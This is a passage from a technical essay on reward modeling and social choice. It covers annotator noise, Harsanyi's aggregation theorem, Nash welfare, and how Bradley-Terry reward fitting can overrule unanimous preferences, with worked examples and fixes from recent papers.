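Noise in people's choices doesn't change the true cone, but it makes the cone harder to estimate. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how AI systems should use what they remember about a user, ten people repeated some comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. We would expect that rate if people picked the answer they truly prefer 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two people with identical preferences would then disagree in 32% of comparisons. If ten people all preferred Q to P, there would be an 11% chance that all ten picked Q.

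Noise can also make an unsafe score look safe. Suppose three people all have Ben's weights of (1, 1), but their estimated weights are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 2). The estimated cone then contains the score 3t + 2b, but the true cone does not. Averaging everyone's data reduces the noise, but it also shrinks the cone to a single ray, so scores that are safe because of real disagreement look unsafe.

Errors can also be systematic. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often answer without a settled opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever seems relevant. When they removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Systematic errors can shift the estimated cone as well as widen it.

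Ghafouri and colleagues also note that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both may answer consistently, so repeating the questions would not reveal that they understand the word differently. Their disagreement would look like a difference in weights, although the two might agree if they were judging the same quality.

### Concerns that nearly everyone shares

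A reward fails the cone test if it ignores something that every user values even slightly, so evidence that users share a concern can be useful even if it doesn't show exactly how much weight each user gives it.

People's stated wishes suggest that some concerns are very widely shared. On a scale from 0 to 100, PRISM participants gave an average importance of 90 to helpful and relevant answers, 89 to factual and informative ones, and 87 to good writing. Answers that reflected their own values averaged only 54, with much more variation. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds similar themes in people's own words, including requests for facts, for admissions of uncertainty and for a friendly manner. But a high average doesn't show that every user cares, and one user who doesn't may accept an output that everyone else rejects. This evidence therefore better supports the claim that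 most users would reject an output than the claim that all would.

The ratings provide less evidence about shared concerns than the survey does. None of the 12 features measures whether an answer is correct. The density of numbers and capitalized words was meant to capture factual content, but it was almost unrelated to how factual people thought an answer was. Relevance is the best candidate for a shared concern, since people valued it on average and the estimated variation in how much each person valued it was close to zero. Its weight still varied between conversations, so the same person may care about it more in some situations than in others.

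The evidence on brevity is weaker still. Chen and colleagues found that 24% of participants explicitly asked for longer answers and 7% for shorter ones, though their rules for detecting requests miss many indirect ones. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), which examined why annotators disagree, found that individuals often differ over how long an answer should be. Neither result rules out a shared dislike of very long answers, because people who want 100 words and people who want 300 may all object to 3,000. Testing this would require showing the same people answers of widely varying length while keeping the other attributes fixed. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment of this kind, with controlled attributes and more judgments from each person.

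## Whether a safe reward must be a weighted sum of users' utilities

The preference-cone test showed that when a score is a weighted sum of attributes, it is safe on every menu only if it is also a weighted sum of the users' utilities. A designer might prefer a different formula, such as multiplying the utilities together to avoid leaving anyone with almost nothing. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, showed that three premises together rule out every formula except a weighted sum.

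### The three premises

The theorem is about lotteries, in which each possible outcome has a known probability. A coin toss between answers Q and R is a lottery, and so is getting Q for certain.

The first premise is that each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy expected-utility theory. This requires a person to rank all lotteries consistently, without sudden jumps when a probability changes slightly. It also requires independence, which means that if Ada prefers Q to P, she must prefer a lottery with a 50% chance of Q to one with a 50% chance of P when the lotteries are otherwise identical. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that we can then give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. If Ada's utilities of 21 for Q, 18 for R and 10 for S are numbers of this kind, she likes R as much as a lottery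 with an 8/11 chance of Q and a 3/11 chance of S.

The second premise is that social preferences, here the reward's ranking of lotteries, satisfy the same theory. This holds automatically because ordinary training is designed to maximise the average reward.

The third premise, a Pareto condition, links the two. Weymark (1994) explains in *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem with Alternative Pareto Principles* that Harsanyi required only that society be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Stronger Pareto conditions restrict the weights more.

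| What the social ranking must do | Weights that follow |
|---|---|
| Treat two lotteries as equal if everyone does | May be negative |
| Rank a lottery at least as high as another if everyone does | None negative |
| Also rank it strictly higher if at least one person does | Can all be positive |

The conclusion is that social utility equals a constant plus λ_1u_1 + … + λ_nu_n, where u_i is person i's utility and λ_i is that person's weight.

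With equal weights of 1, the utilities of Ada, Ben and Cai add up to 4t + 4b. Q and R both score 52, and P and S both score 40. With any other positive weights, Q or R still scores higher than both P and S. For example, doubling Ada's weight gives 6t + 5b, so Q scores 73 and R scores 70.

### Why only a weighted sum works

The proof uses the same geometry as the cone test, with outcomes in place of attributes. We write person i's utility as a vector u_i with one entry per outcome. Replacing one lottery with another changes the probabilities by a vector d and person i's expected utility by u_i·d. Because the entries of d add up to zero, adding a constant to every entry of u_i does not change u_i·d.

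The non-negative weighted sums of the users' utilities, plus any constant, form a convex cone. If the reward lies outside this cone, the separation argument from the cone test gives a change d that makes no user worse off but lowers the reward. To turn d into a choice between two lotteries, we start from the lottery in which every outcome is equally likely and add a multiple of d small enough to keep all the probabilities positive. Every user finds the new lottery at least as good as the original, but the reward ranks it lower, which violates the second Pareto condition in the table.

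*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) uses cones in this way to prove a more general result. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) proves the original theorem using only a table of utilities and some algebra.

A reward can match every preference that users share over single answers and still conflict with one they share over lotteries. Suppose a designer gives P a reward of 0, Q 10, R 6 and S 5. These rewards match both preferences that Ada, Ben and Cai share over single answers, for Q over P and for R over S. But all three users also prefer R to a coin toss between Q and S, by expected utilities of 18 to 15.5, 13 to 11.5 and 21 to 19, while the toss has the higher expected reward, 7.5 to 6.

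Training on this reward would still produce Q, which no user-dominated answer could match. The theorem therefore concerns the whole ranking, not just the top choice. A reward that is not a weighted sum must misrank some pair of lotteries, but this does harm only if the system's choice depends on how that pair is ranked.

### Choosing the weights

The theorem proves that some weights exist, but not what they should be, and more than one set of weights may produce the same reward. Ben's utility is one-third of the sum of Ada's and Cai's, so 4t + 4b is the equal-weight sum of all three utilities, but it is also four times Ben's utility alone, or twice Ada's minus twice Ben's plus twice Cai's. d'Aspremont and Mongin, in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, note that the weights are unique if, for each person, there are two lotteries between which everyone else is indifferent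 but that person is not. No such pair exists for Ben, because he is indifferent whenever Ada and Cai both are.

More seriously, an equal-weight sum, like average utility, depends on the scale of each person's utilities. Multiplying Ada's utilities by ten turns the sum into 22t + 13b, which ranks Q above R by 241 to 214. Restoring the tie requires cutting her weight to one-tenth. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), which applies welfare economics to automated control, accordingly describes Harsanyi's result as bringing in comparisons between people through the weights.

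The economist Amartya Sen objected that a theory of social welfare should set the weights independently of the utilities it adds up. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, responds by considering every possible set of utilities instead of one fixed set. He proves that if society's ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two, the same weights must apply to every set. d'Aspremont and Mongin show that the weights must also be equal under anonymity, which means that swapping two people's utilities makes no difference. These results resolve Sen's formal objection, but a designer who has only Ada's and Cai's choices still has to decide which numbers represent equal gains for them.

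Sen also argued that these utilities describe how people choose under risk and need not measure how well their lives go. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, reply by imagining an observer who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare. They assume that this observer's ranking extends to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. Under some technical conditions, the welfare numbers must then be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and any other observer who accepts the premises must maximise a weighted sum of them. The weights may still be unequal, which they acknowledge as a weakness.

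Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, argues instead that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not refer to one precise scale, so Harsanyi could legitimately choose a scale based on risk. She sees the dispute as largely about the meaning of words. However, she accepts that the theorem supports only a weighted sum, not equal weights.

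One practical way to fix the scales is to give each person's worst option a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1, then add up everyone's utilities. Peitler and Schlag derive two versions of this rule from conditions that include anonymity and strong Pareto. One version takes each person's best and worst from the available options, and the other takes them from all possible options.

On the original menu, the first version gives Q and R 2.73 each and P and S 0.91 each. If we remove S, R becomes Ada's worst option, so her utility for it falls from 0.73 to 0 and Q wins by 2.73 to 2. Everyone likes S less than R, yet removing S breaks the tie in Q's favor. The second version avoids this, but someone has to decide which answers count as possible. Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who is free to tailor the context can justify almost any choice.

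They also show that the preferred pricing can depend on the scale, using a firm that could charge students and adults different prices. A single price would cut the students' total benefit from $10,000 to $2,500 and raise the adults' from $61,250 to $80,000. Adding up the dollars favours the single price. On the 0-to-1 scale, though, the students' benefit falls from 0.25 to 0.06 and the adults' rises only from 0.25 to 0.33, so the sum favours separate prices if the groups are equally large. Both rules are weighted sums that respect unanimity.

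### Users who cannot rank every lottery

Real people often break the first premise. They may be unable to rank two answers, or may treat risk inconsistently. Danan and colleagues handle the inability to rank by representing an undecided person with a set of utility functions. The person prefers one lottery to another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. A single social utility function must then be a weighted sum of one function from each user's set.

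This test can be too permissive. Suppose the only users are Ada, with weights (2, 1) on thoroughness and brevity, and Cai, who cannot decide between (1, 1) and (1, 2). The score 2t + 3b passes because it is a weighted sum of Ada's utility and Cai's second one. If a change adds 4 to thoroughness and subtracts 3 from brevity, Ada gains 5, while Cai either gains 1 or loses 2 and so cannot judge it. The score falls by 1, even though Ada wants the change and Cai does not reject it.

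Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, propose a condition that would prevent this: if nobody considers the old option at least as good as the new one, society must not either. They prove that the social ranking must then take account of every combination of the users' utility functions. A single score would therefore have to pass the test however Cai's indecision resolves, so it would have to count a unit of brevity as worth between half a unit and one unit of thoroughness.

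### Fairness and the coin toss

The second premise conflicts with a common idea of fairness. Suppose everyone must receive the same answer, and Q suits Ada as well as R suits Cai. Tossing a coin seems fairer than simply choosing Q or R, because it gives both of them a chance. The economist Peter Diamond raised this kind of objection in 1967.

Expected-utility theory rules out strictly preferring the toss to both Q and R. Peitler and Schlag explain that, by independence, if the toss is better than Q, then R is better than Q. By the same argument, if the toss is better than R, then Q is better than R. Q and R cannot each be better than the other. A weighted sum may rank Q, R and the toss equally, but it cannot rank the toss above both Q and R.

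The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* defends the premise in the context of CEV, a proposal to base an AI's goals on what people would want on reflection. It argues that equality matters only because people dislike risk, and that their utilities already include this dislike. Adding a separate term for equality could therefore lead the AI to make a choice that everyone opposes.

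A commenter on the post describes a hard case with two agents. One gets a utility of 1 if 90% of the universe becomes paperclips, and the other gets 1 if 90% becomes staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of success. An AI that makes paperclips leaves the second agent with 0 instead of the 0.3 it could expect from fighting, and an AI that makes staples does the same to the first. A fair lottery between the two outcomes gives each agent an expected 0.5. An AI that must leave neither agent worse off than fighting would therefore has to prefer the lottery to both certain outcomes, but no weighted sum of the agents' utilities can rank the lottery above both.

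Another commenter suggests tossing the coin first and then building an AI that carries out the result. That gives each agent the same chance, and the AI satisfies expected-utility theory after the toss. The first commenter objects that this AI would not embody the agents' joint preferences. The suggestion still seems workable for a designer who only wants a fair procedure, since people can choose the weights by lot before training.

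### Agreement based on conflicting beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. When they don't, the Pareto condition becomes doubtful. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler give the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each is at least 85% sure of winning. The men want opposite outcomes, and they agree to fight only because they also disagree about who is likely to win.

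We can adapt an example from Kurata and Nakamura (2025), *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*. A reform gives the politician Ann 30 units of utility in one state of the world and −70 in the other. Her colleague Bob gets −70 in the first state and 30 in the second. Without the reform, both get 0. If each is 80% sure that the state that benefits them will occur, each expects 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10, so both support the reform. Yet their combined utility is −40 in either state. No shared belief could lead both to support it, because each needs the state that benefits them to have a probability above 70%.

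This problem also affects the theorem. If people's tastes are sufficiently varied and each person assigns exact probabilities, the Pareto condition allows society to give everyone positive weight only if they all assign the same probabilities. Kurata and Nakamura describe a result for people who consider a range of probabilities plausible, in which the ranges need only overlap. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds that the problem is worse under a broader model of uncertainty.

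A weaker condition avoids the impossibility by requiring society to follow a unanimous preference only when people agree about how good the relevant outcomes are. Society can then use a weighted sum of everyone's utilities and an average of their beliefs. Under this condition, no one would have to adopt the reform just because Ann and Bob both support it.

The forum post's author suggests that an AI with better probability estimates than its users could ask what they would all want if they knew those probabilities. The condition would then depend on informed preferences and work only as well as the AI's estimates. This does not weaken the case against P, because Ada, Ben and Cai all know how long the answers are and all prefer Q, even though they disagree about how much brevity is worth. The case would be weaker if they all wanted a risky investment tip because each expected to profit at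 the others' expense.

### A compromise that no weighted sum chooses

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) describes a robot taxi that serves two neighbourhoods and has time for three more steps. It can give three rides in the first neighbourhood, or drive to the second and give two rides there, or give one ride in each. If we treat each neighbourhood as a person and each ride as one unit of utility, the options are worth (3, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1).

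None of the three options dominates another, so the compromise (1, 1) is efficient among them. But no weighted sum ranks it first. If the first person has weight w and the second 1 − w, the options score 3w, 2(1 − w) and 1. The first option scores higher than the compromise whenever w is above 1/3, and the second does whenever w is below 1/2, so every w puts at least one of them ahead of the compromise.

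The compromise loses because a lottery can do better for both people. A 40% chance of (3, 0) and a 60% chance of (0, 2) gives each person an average utility of 1.2. Any lottery between these two options that gives the first a probability between 1/3 and 1/2 is also better for both. The separation argument shows that, in general, if there are finitely many options and no non-negative weights make a given option best, some lottery over the other options gives everyone a higher expected utility.

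Whether people should accept the lottery depends partly on what the numbers measure. If they are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, both people already prefer the lottery, because the numbers include their attitudes to risk. But the numbers in the taxi example are counts of rides. If each person's utility is the square root of the number of rides, the lottery is worth 0.69 to the first person and 0.85 to the second, and both prefer the compromise, which is worth 1 to each. With equal weights, the compromise now also has the highest total, at 2 against 1.73 and 1.41. Similarly, the weights that Ada, Ben and Cai put on thoroughness and brevity do not by themselves show how they feel about risk.

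A second objection is that one person will certainly end up with nothing. Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a reason to reject a Pareto condition that applies before the draw, since everyone already knows the result will be unequal, whoever wins.

But if the two people themselves care about that inequality, their utilities for (3, 0) and (0, 2) should already be lower. If they don't, the compromise gives both of them something they like less than the lottery. The case for the lottery therefore seems strong when the utilities are well measured and both people trust the draw. It is stronger when the choice recurs, because they can take turns. Over ten days, serving the first neighbourhood on four days and the second on six gives each person 12 rides, while compromising every day gives each 10. The compromise is easier to defend when a designer has only rough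 scores and the decision happens once.

### What Nash welfare chooses

Nash welfare multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. Peng and colleagues use the geometric mean, which ranks outcomes in the same order when there is no uncertainty. Any option that leaves someone with 0 has a product of 0, so Nash welfare picks the compromise from the three options, as would a rule that maximises the lowest utility.

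With lotteries, the result depends on whether we multiply before or after taking the average.

| Option | Average utilities | Average of the products | Product of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 40% first, 60% second | 1.2 and 1.2 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 50% first, 50% second | 1.5 and 1 | 0 | 1.5 |

Multiplying utilities before averaging favours the compromise, because each possible result of the lotteries leaves someone with nothing. This satisfies expected-utility theory but goes against both people's preference for the 40–60 lottery. Averaging before multiplying favours the 50–50 lottery, which has the highest product of average utilities. This method never goes against a unanimous preference among lotteries when the average utilities are positive, but it violates independence by ranking the 50–50 lottery above both of its possible results. Each method therefore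 gives up a different one of Harsanyi's premises. A safe social ranking doesn't have to be a weighted sum if it can depend on average utilities rather than only on an average reward.

Nash welfare also avoids the problem of scale, because multiplying Ada's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the ranking does depend on the zero point, which in bargaining theory is usually what each person would get without an agreement. For the original menu, Q and R tie, with products of 4,914 each. If Ada's fallback were worth 17 and the others' 0, the products would be 936 for Q and 273 for R, so Ada's better fallback would settle the disagreement in her favour.

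Peitler and Schlag reject Nash's bargaining rule because it violates expected-utility theory, and recommend adding utilities on the 0-to-1 scale instead. In the taxi example, with (0, 0) as the fallback, the first and second options each total 1 and the compromise totals 0.83.

Training a system to maximise Nash welfare is also harder than training it on a sum. Peng and colleagues consider an agent that has already earned (0, 10) for two users and can now add either (1, 1) or (10, 0). Taken alone, (1, 1) has the higher product, but adding it gives totals of (1, 11), with a product of 11, while adding (10, 0) gives (10, 10), with a product of 100. The agent therefore must track what each user has already received. Their algorithm does this and finds approximately optimal policies. However, it is guaranteed to be efficient only for a fixed number of users, so it suits a few groups better than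 millions of individuals.

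## How a reward learned from pooled comparisons can overrule a unanimous preference

Designers who train on human judgment rarely choose a weight for each user. They pool everyone's comparisons and fit a single reward, so the fitting procedure determines how much each person's preferences count. Whether that reward matches unanimous preferences depends mostly on how freely it can score each output.

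### When each answer can have any reward

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley-Terry fitting ranks answers by Borda count when the reward can take any value for each answer, people compare all pairs equally often, and the data are unlimited. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by its average rank across voters, which amounts to counting how often it beats another option.

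At the best fit, no small change in one answer's reward can reduce the loss, so each answer's average predicted win rate must equal its average actual win rate. A higher reward means higher predicted win rates, so answers that win more often must have higher rewards.

We can check this on the original four answers, assuming that Ada, Ben and Cai always pick the answer they prefer and that Ben's ties split evenly.

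| Answer | Average win rate against the other three | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 72% | 1.61 |
| R | 72% | 1.61 |
| P | 28% | 0 |
| S | 28% | 0 |

These rewards predict that Q beats P in 83% of comparisons. The true figure is 100%, but the rewards still rank Q above P, as Borda count always does when everyone prefers Q to P. Anyone who prefers P to some third answer also prefers Q to it, so Q wins at least as often as P against every other answer, and it also beats P.

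In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) define Pareto optimality as the requirement that a learned reward rank one output above another whenever every person does. They credit Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia with an earlier proof that Bradley-Terry fitting meets this requirement when the reward is unrestricted.

Another weakness of Borda count is that near-copies of an answer can change the result, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. If the data included a second copy of S, R's average win rate would rise to 79% and Q's would fall to 71%, breaking their tie. But no number of copies could put P above Q, because the argument about unanimous pairs works for any collection of answers.

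### When the reward depends on features

Learning a separate reward for each answer provides no way to score answers that nobody has compared. Reward models therefore compute the reward from features of the answer, so changing one answer's reward can also change the rewards of others. Ge and colleagues study the simplest version, which they call linear social choice. Each answer has a fixed list of features, each voter ranks answers by a weighted sum of them, and the designer fits one set of weights to everyone's rankings. Ada, Ben and Cai fit this description, with thoroughness and brevity as the features.

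Suppose they compare three new answers: F at (8, 3.5), G at (5, 6) and H at (2, 8). Ada's utilities are 19.5, 16 and 12, and Ben's are 11.5, 11 and 10, so both prefer F to G and G to H. Cai's are 15, 17 and 18, so Cai ranks them in the opposite order. Every comparison therefore splits two to one.

If each answer's reward could be set freely, the best fit would be 0.94 for F, 0.47 for G and 0 for H. The gaps are equal because the votes are the same for each neighbouring pair. Thoroughness also falls in equal steps, from 8 to 5 to 2, so weights of 0.156 on thoroughness and 0 on brevity reproduce these gaps exactly, and no other weights do.

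The fitted reward therefore scores only thoroughness. It gives P 1.56 and Q 1.25, although all three users prefer Q. An earlier example had the same result because the users had compared only equally brief answers. Here, F, G and H differ in brevity by up to 4.5 points, but the reward still ignores brevity because the votes record only which answer won, not by how much. Moving from G to F reduces brevity more than moving from H to G, but the votes are two to one in both cases.

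Nobody in this example compared P with Q, but missing comparisons are not the only cause of such reversals. Ge and colleagues prove that a linear reward can reverse a unanimous preference even when the data contain every voter's choice on every pair.

### The six-candidate counterexample

Their theorem covers a large family of fitting methods. A loss function ℓ assigns each vote a penalty based on the losing output's reward minus the winner's. The theorem holds if ℓ falls below ℓ(0) at some point and is either convex and nondecreasing or strictly convex. The Bradley-Terry loss meets these conditions. For any such loss, there are outputs, features and voters for which the linear reward that minimizes the loss ranks one output above another that every voter prefers.

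The construction has four steps:

1. Take three outputs with features a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). A majority ranks them a, b, c, and everyone else ranks them c, b, a.
2. Fit the weights. With the Bradley-Terry loss and a two-thirds majority, the best weights are (0.47, 0). As with F, G and H, equal steps in the first feature explain the votes, so the second gets no weight.
3. Add a near-copy of each output. Copies a′ and b′ have ε less of the first feature than the originals. Copy c′ is at (−ε, δε), where δ is between 0 and 1, so it has slightly less of the first feature than c and slightly more of the second.
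4. Choose voters who all prefer c′ to c. If ε were 0, each original comparison would simply appear four times and the best weights would not change. For small enough ε they change only a little, so they still favour the first feature and rank c above c′.

The last step of the published proof contains a slip. It gives the majority weights of (1, 1), under which c′ has a utility of −ε + δε. This is negative because δ is below 1, so these voters prefer c, whose utility is 0, and the preference for c′ is not unanimous. Weights of (1, k), for any k above 1/δ, repair the proof because they give c′ a positive utility of (kδ − 1)ε and leave the rest of the majority's ranking unchanged. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, also note that the proof uses a wrong value and that the theorem still holds after the correction.

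The table shows the corrected example with ε = 0.1, δ = 0.5 and k = 3. Two voters have weights (1, 3) and one has weights (−1, 0). The best Bradley-Terry weights are about (0.42, 0.09).

| Output | Features | Utility for the two voters | Utility for the third voter | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.93 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| b | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.51 |
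| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three voters prefer c′ to c, but the reward ranks c higher. The reward also fails the cone test, because every vector in these voters' preference cone has a second weight at least three times its first, and the fitted weights are far from meeting that condition.

The highest reward still goes to a, which two of the three voters like best. The reversal would change what the system produces only if it had to choose between c and c′, for example because it could not produce the other four.

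### Rules that look only at majorities

The learned reward in the counterexample also violates a second requirement, pairwise majority consistency. If a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair and a linear reward can produce that ranking, the learned reward should produce it. In the example, the majority's ranking meets both conditions, but the learned reward produces a different ranking.

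This suggests replacing the individual votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems already do this and treat the minority votes as noise. Ge and colleagues prove that fitting a linear reward to majority choices satisfies pairwise majority consistency, but that no linear rule that uses only those choices can always respect a unanimous preference.

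The proof uses nine outputs with four features. Eight have a value of 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the others. The ninth, called the compromise here, has 0.2 on all four. A majority of the five voters prefers the compromise to each of the other outputs, but no linear reward can rank it first. If the largest absolute weight is 1, one of the eight outputs gets a reward of 1, while the compromise gets at most 0.8.

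So any linear rule must rank some other output above the compromise. Whichever output that is, Ge and colleagues construct five rankings that produce the same majority verdicts and in which all five voters prefer the compromise to it. A rule that uses only the majority verdicts gives the same result for these rankings, so it still places that output above the compromise, against the preference of every voter. The voters' full rankings contain the information the rule lacks, because they show whether a vote was three to two or five to nothing.

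### Disagreement as a budget

Hollender and Kraiczy explain why fitting goes wrong. When voters disagree about a pair, the loss contains a penalty for each order, so a large gap between the two rewards gives a high loss whichever output has the higher reward. Disputed comparisons therefore keep the weights small, much as a fixed limit on their size would. The best fit puts this limited weight where it reduces the total loss most. Long comparisons, between outputs with very different features, count for more than short ones, and so do comparisons in directions that occur often in the data.

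In the six-output example, a and c are 2.2 units apart, while c and c′ are 0.11 apart. At the fitted weights, the loss on the unanimous pair is 0.712 per voter. Turning the weights to the majority's direction without changing their length would reduce that loss only to 0.690. In twelve of the fourteen disputed pairs, the outputs are farther apart than in the unanimous pair, most of them many times farther, so these pairs determine the result.

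Hollender and Kraiczy isolate the effect of the budget with a single voter and three outputs. To put numbers on their example, let the voter's weights be (0.5, 1) and the outputs be a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1). The voter's utilities are 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so the voter prefers c to b. If the reward's weights must form a vector of length 1, the best Bradley-Terry fit is about (0.998, 0.055). This gives b a reward of 0 and c a reward of −0.09, so the reward ranks b above c.

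Option a differs greatly from both b and c, almost entirely in the first feature, so nearly all the weight goes there. The difference between c and b is too small to matter much. Without the limit on the length of the weight vector, large enough multiples of (0.5, 1) would rank all three pairs correctly with a loss close to zero. So even one person's perfectly consistent choices can produce the error if something limits the weights, and with several voters, their disagreements can limit them.

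### More flexible rewards

Making the reward more flexible than a linear function doesn't guarantee that it can fit the disputed pairs and the unanimous pair at once. For polynomials of any fixed degree, Hollender and Kraiczy construct outputs and voters for which the best reward still reverses a unanimous preference. The construction needs 8 outputs for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10.

In this construction, two-thirds of the voters care only about one attribute, x, and the rest care only about another, y. Everyone prefers an output at (δ, δ), for some small δ, to one at (0, 0), but they agree on no other pair. Among the remaining outputs, y tends to fall faster than x rises, so the score −x − y tracks the majority's ranking. There are enough of these outputs that no other polynomial of the permitted degree fits as well. The best reward is therefore close to −x − y, which falls as either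 attribute rises, even though no voter dislikes either attribute.

Hollender and Kraiczy's second result covers neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width, whose parameters must stay within some bound. Its construction uses 27 outputs for a width of 2 and 1,683 for a width of 10. They conjecture that the result also holds for deeper networks and for transformers, the kind of network behind language models, as long as the architecture is fixed.

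Hollender and Kraiczy propose treating written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. A reversed unanimous preference then means that the reward favours an answer that is both less helpful and more harmful than another. Such an attribute-dominated answer is harder to excuse than P, which at least excels at something. Unanimity is also far more common among a few principles than among thousands of people. The six-output example fits this reading if one principle counts twice as much as the other.

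### Building unanimity into the rule

Ge and colleagues propose a method called Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, which is guaranteed to meet both requirements. An output's Copeland score is the number of other outputs that a majority ranks below it. The method fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the outputs that a linear reward can place there while keeping the positions already filled and respecting every unanimous preference, and it picks the one with the highest Copeland score. In the six-output example, it returns the two voters' ranking, with c′ above c.

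One drawback is that the third voter influences that ranking only by agreeing about c′ and c. Another is that merging two groups of voters can change the ranking even when each group produces the same one separately, as an example from Ge and colleagues shows. The method also specifies only an order. Many different weights can produce that order with different gaps between the rewards, and reinforcement learning depends on those gaps.

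The calculation can require solving a number of linear programs proportional to the square of the number of outputs. It requires the unanimous pairs and the direction of each majority preference, but not complete rankings. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating both from samples. As Nasipuri and colleagues point out, the method also requires that some linear reward orders every unanimous pair correctly. If no such reward exists, the method cannot fill even the first position.

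### Spreading the comparisons evenly

Hollender and Kraiczy keep ordinary loss-based training but change the data. They prove that a linear reward respects unanimity if comparisons point equally in all directions of feature space and all have the same length, provided that at least two voters have different directions. The guarantee also covers directions missing from any particular set of outputs, so it would rule out the failure with F, G and H, where the reversed pair was not in the data.

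With such even data, a voter's loss depends only on the length of the reward's weight vector and its angle to that voter's weight vector. If the reward reverses a unanimous preference, we can rotate its vector closer to every voter's without changing its length. Everyone's loss then falls, so the original weights were not the best fit. For Ada, Ben and Cai, even data would produce equal weights on thoroughness and brevity, because swapping the two attributes swaps Ada with Cai.

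A developer can easily make the lengths equal by dividing each difference in features by its length before computing the loss. Spreading the directions evenly is harder, and may require giving rare kinds of comparison more weight or collecting new comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons this would take, but the number could be very large for a language model with thousands of features. Evenly spread directions are not enough on their own, because the failure can still occur when lengths vary.

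Pairwise majority consistency can still fail with perfectly even data, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect. If each voter has one of two sets of weights, requiring this consistency makes the reward follow the larger group. If one group grew from 49% to 51% of voters, the reward would switch from the other group's weights to its own, whereas ordinary fitting produces weights somewhere in between.

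### Allowing exceptions for individual outputs

Nasipuri and colleagues keep the features and comparisons fixed and ask how much a linear reward must be adjusted to fit the comparisons. They add a term called slack to each output's reward, making it θ·x + s, where θ is the vector of weights, x is the output's features and s is its slack. For example, if three outputs have a single feature with values of 0, 1 and 2, no linear reward can rank the middle one first. With a weight of 1, adding a slack of 1.001 to the middle output raises its reward to 2.001, just above the third output's 2.

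A linear program then finds the smallest total slack needed to rank every unanimous pair correctly by at least a small margin. It imposes the same condition on majority preferences, after dropping enough of them to remove any cycles in which majorities prefer output A to B, B to C, and C to A. A solution always exists, whatever the voters' rankings.

Slack is specific to particular outputs, so it cannot help score new ones. Only the weights can be used for that, and without the slack they may rank some of the pairs in reverse order. A further version of the program therefore adds a penalty for each pair that the weights alone fail to separate by the margin.

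Nasipuri and colleagues tested their method on data that Google DeepMind had collected for a study of AI-assisted deliberation. For each question, five people ranked four statements written by a language model. The test combined 500 questions and their 2,000 statements, and used 768 features from an existing text-embedding model. The table gives the share of pairs that the weights alone reversed.

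| Method | All pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Least slack | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Least slack plus the charge | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The paper reports the improvement in the first column as 16.12%, which is the drop in percentage points from 17.51% to 1.39%, so the method removed about 92% of the violations. Most of the violations involved majorities that were not unanimous. Four statements form six pairs, so there were at most 3,000 pairs in all, and the percentages imply that about a quarter were unanimous. Bradley-Terry fitting therefore reversed at most about 17 unanimous pairs, and the new method about 3.

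There are several reasons to be cautious about the comparison. The researchers counted violations on the same pairs used to fit the weights, so the results don't show how either method would rank new statements. They also limited every weight to between −1 and 1. This hardly affects the linear programs, which need only a tiny margin, but Bradley-Terry fitting tends toward larger gaps, and a limit on the weights can itself cause reversals, as the one-voter example showed. Finally, the Bradley-Terry fit stopped after at most 100 steps, which may not have been enough for 768 weights.

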